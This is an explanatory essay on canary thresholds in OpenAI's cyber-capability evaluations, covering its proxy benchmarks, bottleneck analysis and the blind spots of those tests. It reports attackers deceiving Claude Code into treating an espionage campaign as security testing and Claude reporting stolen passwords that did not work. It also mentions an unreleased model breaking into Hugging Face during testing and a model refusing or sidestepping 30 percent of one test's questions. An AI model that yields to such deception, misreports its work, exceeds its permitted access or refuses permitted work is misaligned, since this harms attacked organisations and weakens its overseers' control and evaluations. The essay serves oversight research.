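# Canary thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities in AI models

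## What a canary threshold is

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running software, under safeguards that it reserves for models with "High" capability in cybersecurity. In the safety report released with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had this capability. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because the model had met all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", so the company could not rule the capability out.

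A canary threshold is a test result, chosen in advance, that warns that an AI model may have reached a dangerous capability. Developers rely on such warnings because they cannot test the capability directly, for example by letting a model attack a working power grid to see whether it could bring the grid down. Instead, they give the model exercises that resemble parts of an attack and choose the score that will count as a warning. The name refers to the canaries that coal miners once carried underground, because carbon monoxide overcame the birds before it overcame the miners. A bird's collapse was reason enough to leave the mine, although it didn't show how much gas was present.

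### From severe harm to a warning

A canary threshold makes sense only as part of a chain of reasoning that starts with a harm and ends with an action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets out most of that chain. For cybersecurity, it runs as follows.

| Link | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Severe harm | The death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
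| Threat model | An account of how attackers could use a model to cause that harm |
| Capability threshold | A written description of the dangerous ability; at the High level, removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Proxy tests | Hacking puzzles, vulnerable web applications and emulated computer networks |
| Pass marks | The scores at which each test counts as crossed |
| Response | Safeguards that must be in place before release |

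A canary threshold is the pass mark on a test. When a model reaches it, the developer has to decide whether to act as though the model had the ability in the written description.

OpenAI deliberately set a high bar for severe harm, which excludes most of what people ordinarily call cybercrime. Its February report separates phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware from the sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion or disruption that concerned the company. OpenAI also applies five criteria before it tracks a type of capability this closely. The capability must have a plausible causal path to harm, and that harm must be severe. The harm must also be something nobody could cause at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, the capability must be measurable, meaning that someone can build tests whose results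 closely track the potential for harm.

OpenAI puts dangers that it cannot yet measure rigorously in a separate list of research topics, without the same thresholds and obligations. For the dangers it does track, the scheme depends on turning a written description of a capability into a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for it. Anyone can check whether a model solves a puzzle, but even with a precise score, it takes judgment to decide how much that result indicates about the model's ability to carry out a campaign against a defended company.

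### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's current version, describes two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a High model would let attackers do much more of what they already do. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

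The two levels also carry different obligations. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release to outsiders. Before any large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires protection against the model itself misbehaving. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A mistaken warning at the High level would therefore restrict a product somewhat, while one at the Critical level could stop a research programme.

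### Scalable evaluations, indicators and deep dives

In its account of how it measures capabilities, OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of evidence and does not use the word "canary". "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests of proxies that can be run on every new model the framework covers. Each has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI has decided beforehand is a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" are slower studies that check whether the automated tests are measuring the right thing. They include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from a model, consultations with specialists, and assessments by independent organisations. OpenAI adopted this division because it had begun to release models too often for expert studies to keep up.

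Staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group may find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or it may ask for a deep dive. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend nothing further. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. No score triggers a finding automatically, because the group also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were.

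The cybersecurity chapter of the February report uses the phrase "canary thresholds" without defining it. In the biology chapter, OpenAI kept the older term, "indicative threshold", and set it at 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, for a test on repairing faulty laboratory protocols. Canary thresholds are probably the indicative thresholds of the cybersecurity tests under another name. Both are preset results on proxy tests that signal only that a model *may* have reached a capability threshold.

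In the cybersecurity chapter, OpenAI added that excelling on all three of its tests is necessary but not sufficient for High capability. This explains the February decision. A model that fails any of the tests lacks High capability, but one that passes all three may or may not have it. Earlier models had each fallen short on at least one test; GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, was not consistent enough. OpenAI used these failures, along with other evidence, to conclude that those models were below High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability that way, and it had no other evidence strong enough to do so.

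Holden Karnofsky had described this predicament more than a year earlier in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Karnofsky argued that easy tests are useful while models are weak, because a model that fails them is clearly far from dangerous. Once models improve, passing an easy test shows neither that they are safe nor that they are dangerous. Karnofsky proposed describing "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could run in practice, and then designing tests that are easier to run and that a model would have to pass on the way to passing the limit evals. Failing one of these easier tests would then count as evidence against the dangerous capability. A model that passed even the limit evals might still be harmless in the real world, but developers would have no practical way to show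 it, and Karnofsky thought they should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

OpenAI's February decision rests on a similar presumption, though it came after tests that OpenAI regarded as well short of real-world conditions. The company's framework provides for early work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold, even before a formal finding. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker condition, so OpenAI was more cautious than its framework strictly required. That is to its credit, but the framework gives little guidance on how much doubt should trigger this work.

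### How the term came into use

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023. The second version, from April 2025, dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in the company's decisions. OpenAI first used it to assess o3 and o4-mini, and determined that neither reached High in any category. By August 2025, the company spoke of "treating" models as High. It decided to treat one of its GPT-5 models that way in biology and chemistry, as it had already done with its ChatGPT agent product.

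Cybersecurity followed within months. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the solver has to break into a system or program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The canary thresholds appeared two months later. OpenAI used the same sentence about them for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, even though that model completed 73 percent of the emulated-network scenarios, compared with 80 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex.

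OpenAI then applied the same reasoning to the higher, Critical level. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. On September 1, after further tests, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. Here "cannot rule out" was a provisional verdict, which OpenAI replaced with a positive one within four weeks.

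The rules behind these terms are changing. In May OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. It was rewriting the framework because of Astra and because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Meanwhile, the two levels have stayed in use. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted security researchers, as Critical.

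### Similar devices under other names

The nearest equivalent to OpenAI's canary is the "alert threshold" that Google DeepMind attaches to its early-warning tests. A model that reaches one may be close to a "critical capability level", the company's counterpart to a capability threshold. Karnofsky uses "tripwire" for the dangerous capability itself, so that term belongs with the written descriptions, not the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Google, uses "leading indicators" for early signs that a capability is emerging. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives examples that include broad knowledge benchmarks and, during training, how well a model predicts the next word in technical text. The Forum also describes "bottleneck assessments", which test for the specific skills that experts think attackers lack and would need to cause severe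 harm. If a model has those skills, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or simulate the threat more fully. OpenAI's cybersecurity canaries closely fit the description of bottleneck assessments.

A "canary string", unlike a canary threshold, is a unique run of characters that the makers of a benchmark place in its files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. If a model can later reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the benchmark, and its score may reflect memory more than skill. A model that has memorised the answers could cross a canary threshold without the ability that the test was meant to detect.

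### Words for reading a test result

A **false alarm** occurs when a model crosses a canary threshold but lacks the dangerous capability. For example, a model might cross the threshold by completing every exercise on an emulated network without defenders, even though real defenders would notice and expel it within minutes.

A **miss** is the opposite error, in which a model has the capability but does not cross the threshold. For example, a model able to carry out a week-long intrusion might fail the same exercises because the testers stopped it after an hour. OpenAI says it aims for tests with both high precision (few of the warnings are false alarms) and high recall (few of the dangerous models are missed). Tests that a model must be able to pass to have the capability, but that models without it may also pass, prioritize recall.

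To **rule out** a capability is to conclude from test results that a model is below the capability threshold. In its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI declined to rule out High capability in cybersecurity but ruled it out for the ability to speed up AI research, where High means performing like a capable mid-career research engineer. One of the AI research tests used 20 problems that had each held up an OpenAI team for more than a day, and the model did slightly worse than its predecessor.

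**Elicitation** is the use of prompting, tools, repeated attempts and computing power to bring out a model's best performance in testing. A low score after poor elicitation is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower on one biology test because it refused or sidestepped 30 percent of the questions, even though it may have known the answers. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even with careful elicitation, the company treats its results as a lower bound on what a determined user might extract.

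**Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10 percent and a pass@12 of about 72 percent. OpenAI reports pass@12 for its hacking puzzles, to measure the best a model can do, and pass@1 for its web-application test, to measure how reliably a model succeeds. Reliability also matters to an attacker, because each failed break-in gives the defender a chance to notice.

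## What it means to remove a bottleneck on cyber operations

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests are proxies for one sentence of its Preparedness Framework, which rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is a scarce input, such as skilled people's time, that limits how many operations an attacker can run or how well they go. According to OpenAI, a model could remove one by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The significance of crossing a canary threshold depends on what the framework's sentence covers, and most of its words leave room for disagreement.

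### The High threshold, clause by clause

| Wording | Plain meaning | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "removes" | The scarce input no longer holds attackers back | How much of the limit has to go |
| "existing bottlenecks" | Limits that attackers already face | Which year's tools form the baseline |
| "scaling" | Running more operations | How many more, and by whom |
| "automating end-to-end cyber operations" | The model carries an operation from start to finish | How much human help is still compatible with "automating" |
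| "reasonably hardened targets" | Systems with decent defences | Which defences, and whether anyone is watching |
| "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Flaws that are useful in a real attack | Which software, and how reliably the attack must work |

"Existing" may be the most important word in OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, because the threshold gives no date for comparison. For biology, OpenAI compares a model's help to that of tools available in 2021, and for AI research it compares a model's effect to the productivity of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. If assessors compare a new model with what attackers could do in 2021, they count everything that AI has added since. If they compare it with last year's models, each release can look like a small step even when the total increase is large. A fixed date is the safer reading, and it fits the rough 2021 baseline in OpenAI's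 criteria for tracking a capability.

"Scaling" could refer to two kinds of growth. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which lets attackers work faster and on more targets. OpenAI's description of the harm behind the High level mentions the volume of existing attacks, which either kind of growth would raise. In December 2025, Axios reported, the company tied its concern to models that can work unattended for longer, which it thought would enable brute-force attacks. An attacker who can easily try thousands of approaches has less need of an expert who knows the right one. OpenAI's wording does not specify whether attacks would have to double or grow a hundredfold.

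Because of the "OR", a model needs only one of the two routes. It could be High by finding and exploiting flaws on its own, even if it couldn't navigate a company's network. The word "including" comes before both routes, so they may be examples and not a complete list. If so, a model that removed a bottleneck in another way would also be High.

For the first route, much depends on the target. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' thresholds, and Meta's is more concrete than OpenAI's. Meta refers to a company-sized network protected according to best practice, for example with every patch installed and multi-factor authentication. Even so, the Forum found limited agreement on what counts as best practice. OpenAI's "reasonably" presumably means less protection than the hardened critical systems named at the Critical level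 have, but it doesn't specify whether the target has a security team that responds to alarms. This matters because a fully patched network is much easier to attack when nobody is watching it.

The second route raises a different problem, because counting flaws is easier than judging how much they matter. Reuters reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. With so many flaws, some very likely matter in practice. But a severity rating measures how much damage a flaw could do, and an attacker also needs a target that runs the affected software and a way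 to reach it. Many kernel flaws are useful only to someone who already has some access to the machine. The counts also don't show how much the researchers themselves contributed, which determines whether the work counts as "automating".

### Removing, easing and showing potential

People discussing these results often confuse three claims. The first is that a model *removes* a bottleneck, so the scarce input no longer limits the attacker. The second is that it *eases* the bottleneck, so a step takes less time or skill but attackers still have to wait for it. The third, much weaker claim is that the model's test results *indicate potential* to do one or the other.

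Suppose only one member of a criminal group can write exploits, and each exploit takes a month. A model that scores well on exploit-writing puzzles might ease this bottleneck, but the score alone doesn't show that it would. Showing that would require comparing people of similar skill working with and without the model, and finding that those with it finish sooner or succeed more often. The people without it would need the usual tools, including search engines, so that the measured benefit doesn't include help available elsewhere.

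Removal is even harder to establish. With the model, the group might produce an exploit every day but have nobody to sort through the stolen files. The old bottleneck would be gone, but the number of completed operations might hardly change. Showing that a model removes the bottlenecks *to scaling* therefore requires measuring how many whole operations the attackers complete per hour of human work, under realistic conditions and with failures counted. Evidence from real attacks could also serve, if investigators could tell how much of the work a model had done.

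Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, made two claims about bottlenecks in *Model Evaluation*, its note on GPT-5.3-Codex. It described OpenAI's High designation as a cautious way to deploy a model, and wrote that canary thresholds may trigger it by indicating "potential to reduce bottlenecks for scaling cyber operations". This claim concerns only potential, and it uses the weaker "reduce" where OpenAI's threshold has "removes". Irregular also concluded that the model does ease bottlenecks, especially in finding and exploiting flaws when the task is clearly defined. It expected the model to help moderately skilled operators most and to help experts with narrow subtasks.

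Irregular's evidence that the model eases a bottleneck is indirect. The model worked alone in the tests Irregular described, and Irregular reported no comparison of people working with and without it. Strong results on clearly defined tasks make it plausible that an operator would save time on similar ones, but they don't show how much. The model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which is evidence against it removing a bottleneck. Irregular warned against reading its results as a measure of how effective real attacks would be.

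### How analysts find bottlenecks

To judge any of these claims, an evaluator has to know where the bottlenecks are. OpenAI used past incidents to choose three skills to test. Rodriguez and colleagues also started from real attacks, but they tried to estimate the cost of each part.

They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with Google's records of other incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack, favouring those that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

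- phishing, which tricks people into giving up access;
- malware, including ransomware and worms;
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which passes commands to a website's database;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages;
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

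For each type of attack, the team listed the steps that tend to slow attackers down. In a zero-day attack, for instance, the attacker has to find an unknown flaw, turn it into a reliable exploit and use it before the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it.

The team then checked its ideas about bottlenecks against thirteen major attacks since 2010. They included the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two attacks and estimated what it would take to repeat each phase. They assumed that an expert of median skill at Google would do the work without AI tools. Two experts independently assessed each of seven attacks, and for each of the other six, a second expert commented on the first one's estimate.

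Rodriguez and colleagues converted the estimated days of work into money using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase of an attack a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources. The phases come from the "Cyberattack Chain", a standard breakdown by the defence company Lockheed Martin.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
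|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious software or other means of attack | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain control | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
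| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Weaponization stands out, with an average cost of about five months of an expert's pay at the assumed salary. The average for actions on objectives is even higher, but almost entirely because of SolarWinds; without that campaign, it falls to $16,500. Bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases in the large data breaches than in the other attacks, so a model that sped up only weaponization would help some attackers much more than others.

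These figures are informed guesses by people at one company about a small set of famous attacks. The experts worked from detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, so the estimates may understate the cost of research and planning. Repeating a known attack costs less than devising one, because somebody else has already found out which approaches fail. A 10 percent share of cost is also an imperfect sign of scarcity, because a phase that costs little on average can still stop most attackers if it takes a skill that very few people have.

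After identifying the bottlenecks, the team tested for them by running an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight Google model, on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The model could issue at most 30 commands in each challenge. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

The model's success rate also varied by skill. It was 40 percent for operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30 percent for malware development, about 11 percent for reconnaissance and 6 percent for exploiting vulnerabilities. The model often got a command's syntax slightly wrong, fell back on generic strategies or repeated small variations of an approach that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Far stronger models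 have come out since, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

The method has lasted better, but its final step is incomplete. The team planned to express each result as a change in an attacker's costs, by measuring the time saved or the expertise no longer needed, but instead published success rates and a chart of *potential* savings by phase. Solving 30 percent of malware challenges doesn't reduce the cost of malware by 30 percent. The saving could be close to nothing if the model fails on exactly the tasks that take experts longest, or much larger if an expert can quickly repair its failed attempts. In terms of the three claims, the study carefully estimates where the bottlenecks are and gives evidence that AI could ease them, but it doesn't measure the easing itself.

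The Frontier Model Forum offers developers a shorter list of bottleneck assessments for cybersecurity. These would check whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, discovering zero-day flaws, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. The last is hardly a bottleneck, since it covers nearly all of OpenAI's first route to High. The others overlap with the DeepMind phases, and comparing a model with existing resources is the right way to test whether it eases a bottleneck. But the Forum acknowledged that its members have not agreed on what "significant" means, or on which combination of results would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

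In its earlier guidance on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum pointed out three ways this approach can fail. The experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, so a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way. An attacker may also combine two models that cover each other's weaknesses, although developers usually test models one at a time. And a model that fails with today's tools may pass with better ones next year. The Forum's alternative is to simulate large parts of an attack from start to finish, which avoids guessing the bottlenecks but costs far more.

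### From faster steps to more operations

Two simple calculations, using invented numbers, show why results on single steps are a poor guide to whole operations.

Suppose an operation takes 100 hours of work and a model makes 60 of them go ten times as fast. Those 60 hours shrink to 6, the other 40 don't change, and the operation takes 46 hours. The attacker works 100/46, or about 2.2, times as fast. If the model instead speeds up 90 of the hours tenfold, the total falls to 9 + 10 = 19 hours, and the attacker works about 5.3 times as fast. In general, if a model makes a fraction *f* of the work go *s* times as fast, the whole operation goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

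The part of the work that the model doesn't speed up limits the overall speed-up. If 60 hours of a 100-hour operation took no time, the remaining 40 would still limit the speed-up to a factor of 2.5. If 90 hours took no time, the limit would be 10. These limits are the relevant figures when human time is scarce and the model can work unattended. An expert who needs to spend only 10 hours of every 100 can run ten operations in the time that one used to take, however long the model needs for its share.

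The same reasoning applies to the costs that Rodriguez and colleagues estimated. If weaponization became free, an attack with their average profile would still cost 64 percent as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance became free as well, it would pay for about 2.2 times as many. These figures are rough because no real attack has the average profile and cheaper attacks might draw in new attackers, but they suggest that a model could take over the two most common bottlenecks and still increase the number of attacks by much less than tenfold. If a phase that only just met the 10 percent rule became free instead, the same budget would pay for only about 11 percent more attacks.

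In **Illustration B**, an operation has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently. A model that completes each step 95 percent of the time finishes the whole operation with probability 0.95^32, or about 19 percent. At 99 percent per step, the probability is about 72 percent. The second model would complete the operation almost four times as often as the first, but on a test of single steps the difference between them would look small and might be indistinguishable from noise.

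Recovery from errors matters just as much. If the model that succeeds at 95 percent of steps can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99.75 percent and its chance of finishing the chain to about 92 percent. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex was weak at this, losing track of its reasoning across multiple stages and failing to adapt when its earlier assumptions turned out to be wrong. In a real network, retrying is also risky because the failed attempt may have alerted the defenders.

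If a model can't recover from its own failures, a human expert can step in. Over a 32-step operation, a model that fails at 5 percent of steps will need rescuing 1.6 times on average. An expert who steps in only for those failures may spend minutes on an operation that once took days. Such a model doesn't meet the standard of "automating end-to-end", because it rarely finishes alone, but it could remove most of the bottleneck as measured by operations per expert.

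### The espionage campaign of 2025

One real campaign came close to this arrangement. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

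Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including reconnaissance, finding and exploiting flaws, and sorting stolen data. The human operators chose the targets, built the system that connected Claude to hacking tools (mostly ordinary open-source programs), and deceived the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. After that, by Anthropic's account, they stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to a break-in, authorise the use of stolen passwords or decide which data to take. They also had to check the model's work, because Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

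If Anthropic's percentages measured hours of work, people would have done only 10 to 20 of every 100 hours, so the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations. But the percentages cover only tactical work and leave out the effort of building the system, which the group could spread over many targets. Anthropic also didn't publish what the same operators could do without Claude.

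Outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was as significant as Anthropic suggested. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders and check the account. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools the group had used. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group questioned why attackers would get such compliant and reliable results from models that frustrated everyone else. Ars Technica, which reported Tentler's doubts, also pointed to the low success rate, arguing that automating most of the work is of little use to an attacker if a more conventional operation would have broken into more targets.

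The missing traces are the most serious of these problems, because Anthropic was the only party with the full record of what the model did. The low success rate is harder to interpret. Breaking into a few of 30 organisations may be a poor result for a team that spends months on each, but a good one for a team that spends a few hours. Telling these cases apart requires the number of successful intrusions per hour of human work before and after the group adopted Claude, which no one has published.

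Taken at face value, Anthropic's account supports a strong claim that AI eased a bottleneck. The campaign falls short of OpenAI's first route to High because people approved each major step. It gives little support to the second because the group relied mainly on existing tools rather than newly discovered flaws. But if the hours of human work fell by 80 or 90 percent, the campaign would have achieved much of the scaling that the High threshold is supposed to catch, even though people were still in charge.

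### Whether "automating" sets the bar too high

AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, anticipated this problem when OpenAI adopted the current wording in April 2025. Its commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objected that it requires "automating" operations, since models might first give human attackers an enormous boost, which would be frightening enough. On AI Lab Watch's reading of the framework, a late warning would delay both the safeguards against misuse and protection against the model itself misbehaving inside OpenAI, because cybersecurity was the only category in which reaching High clearly triggered that protection.

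The best reply is that the word "including" can be read as making automation only one example of how a model might remove a bottleneck. On that reading, a model that made every expert ten times as productive could be High without automating anything from end to end. OpenAI's description of the whole category supports this reading, since it covers a model's ability to *assist* with attacks as well as to carry them out. There is also a reason to single out automation, which is that a model that needs no skilled people removes the limit their number places on how many attacks there can be. Illustration A shows how quickly any remaining human work becomes the new limit.

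That reply only partly answers the objection. Whether a threshold covers strong assistance shouldn't depend on a generous reading of "including", and the wording didn't require OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof of automation, as it chose to do. The ceiling set by human work is also less reassuring when the attacker has many skilled people. A fivefold speed-up for a lone amateur may do little harm, but for a state agency with hundreds of trained operators it would be like hiring many hundreds more. The Frontier Model Forum noted that companies' thresholds mostly concern help for low-skilled attackers and generally leave out these well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most damage.

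Anthropic's threshold, as the Forum reproduces it, avoids the difficulty by covering models that significantly "enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, but this introduces another undefined "significantly". OpenAI could make its definition more exact by specifying a level of assistance, such as a fivefold rise in the number of operations an expert can complete compared with using the tools of 2021. Testers could then look for that rise in trials with people, well before a model could finish an operation alone.

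## Choosing the benchmarks

To choose tests for its High threshold, OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. According to OpenAI, all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits that are useful in real operations, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. The company paired each skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way.

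| Skill | Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Break into a program or system and retrieve a hidden string |
| Automating an attack end to end | Cyber Range | Reach a goal on an emulated computer network |
| Operating consistently | CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications |

### From past attacks to three skills

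If a severe attack always takes all three skills, a model that lacks one of them can't carry out such an attack alone. OpenAI therefore treats failure on any one benchmark as evidence against High capability. This argument depends on OpenAI's study of past incidents, but OpenAI doesn't name the incidents or explain how it analysed them.

Those incidents probably fell short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. NotPetya, in 2017, was one of the most destructive cyberattacks on record. Karnofsky cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage from it, far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI was presumably extrapolating from attacks of that size to much larger ones that have not happened yet.

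NotPetya also suggests that attackers don't always need to discover exploits themselves. It relied heavily on EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that had leaked online earlier that year. The attackers still had to build the malware around it. A model that is poor at finding new flaws might therefore still be dangerous if its users already have a supply of known ones.

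Even if every severe attack does require all three skills, the model doesn't have to supply all of them, because people can fill the gaps. OpenAI's written threshold allows for this, because a model can meet it by either of two routes. The canary thresholds are met only if a model passes all three benchmarks. A model that found and exploited hundreds of operating-system flaws but couldn't navigate an unfamiliar network could be High and still fail the Cyber Range. A safer rule would treat a very strong result in exploit discovery as a warning by itself.

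OpenAI may also have fitted the skills to tests it already had. When it assessed o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it used capture-the-flag challenges and the new Cyber Range, and listed both as tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published that November, includes the three skills and CVE-Bench but still lists the range as a test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By February 2026, OpenAI was describing the range as a test of end-to-end operations. Keeping familiar tests makes it easier to follow progress over time, but it also means that the benchmarks match the skills less closely than the neat pairing suggests.

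### Professional capture-the-flag challenges

OpenAI selects publicly available CTF challenges that come with a working copy of the target system. They cover web applications, the analysis of compiled programs, attacks on running programs, cryptography and miscellaneous topics. An in-house expert sorts them by whether they require high-school, college or professional knowledge, and OpenAI now reports results only for the professional level. A challenge at that level must involve at least two linked steps, and copying a textbook example must not be enough to solve it.

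The model gets a Linux computer with common hacking tools and software that lets it run commands much as a person would. It succeeds if it retrieves the hidden string, and OpenAI gives it several attempts.

OpenAI's main reservation is that these challenges have scripted solutions. Each puzzle is designed to contain a flaw that leads to the string when exploited, whereas a real attacker has to decide where to look and may find nothing. The challenges also test technical skill in isolation from the rest of a campaign, such as creating false identities, phishing, blending in with normal activity and adapting to defenders. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related point that a CTF gives the model an explicit objective, while real attackers work in more ambiguous conditions.

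CTFs are therefore an imperfect test of exploit discovery. Solving a hard puzzle shows that a model can exploit a flaw, but not that it can find a valuable one in software that millions of people use. OpenAI seems to have recognised this gap, since it said in November 2025 that it was working on more tests of a model's ability to discover advanced and operationally critical vulnerabilities.

### CVE-Bench

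CVE-Bench contains 40 challenges based on real flaws in free and open-source web applications, including online shops, content-management systems and business tools. Its name refers to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known security flaws. OpenAI runs 34 of the challenges because it had technical trouble moving the full set to its own systems.

The benchmark has an easier setting, in which the model receives a description of the flaw, and a harder one, in which it gets only a general description of its task. OpenAI uses the harder setting. It also withholds the application's source code, so the model has to probe the application from outside, as a remote attacker would. The model succeeds if it finds and exploits the flaw, and OpenAI scores it on single attempts.

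OpenAI's experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, which suits a test of reliability. Reliability matters because an attacker who needs many tries spends more money and risks discovery. OpenAI argued in its November report that a consistent pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones, is incompatible with operations at the scale it associates with High capability.

OpenAI acknowledges that CVE-Bench's coverage is limited. It includes only web applications, and flaws in them generally matter less to major operations than flaws in operating systems. The benchmark's fit with "consistency in operations" is also questionable. An intruder has to be reliable over a long series of dependent steps, whereas CVE-Bench measures reliability on separate break-ins. The Cyber Range would suit measuring consistency better, by counting how often a model completes each scenario, but OpenAI counts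 a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials.

### The Cyber Range

OpenAI built the Cyber Range itself, starting with two scenarios in April 2025. The larger one imitated a small online retailer's network, with a web shop, several other machines and a cloud storage area that held sensitive data. The model began with access to one machine and had to reach the data. The other scenario had only two machines. OpenAI admitted that it lacked realism and was closer to a skills test, but included it as an easier first step.

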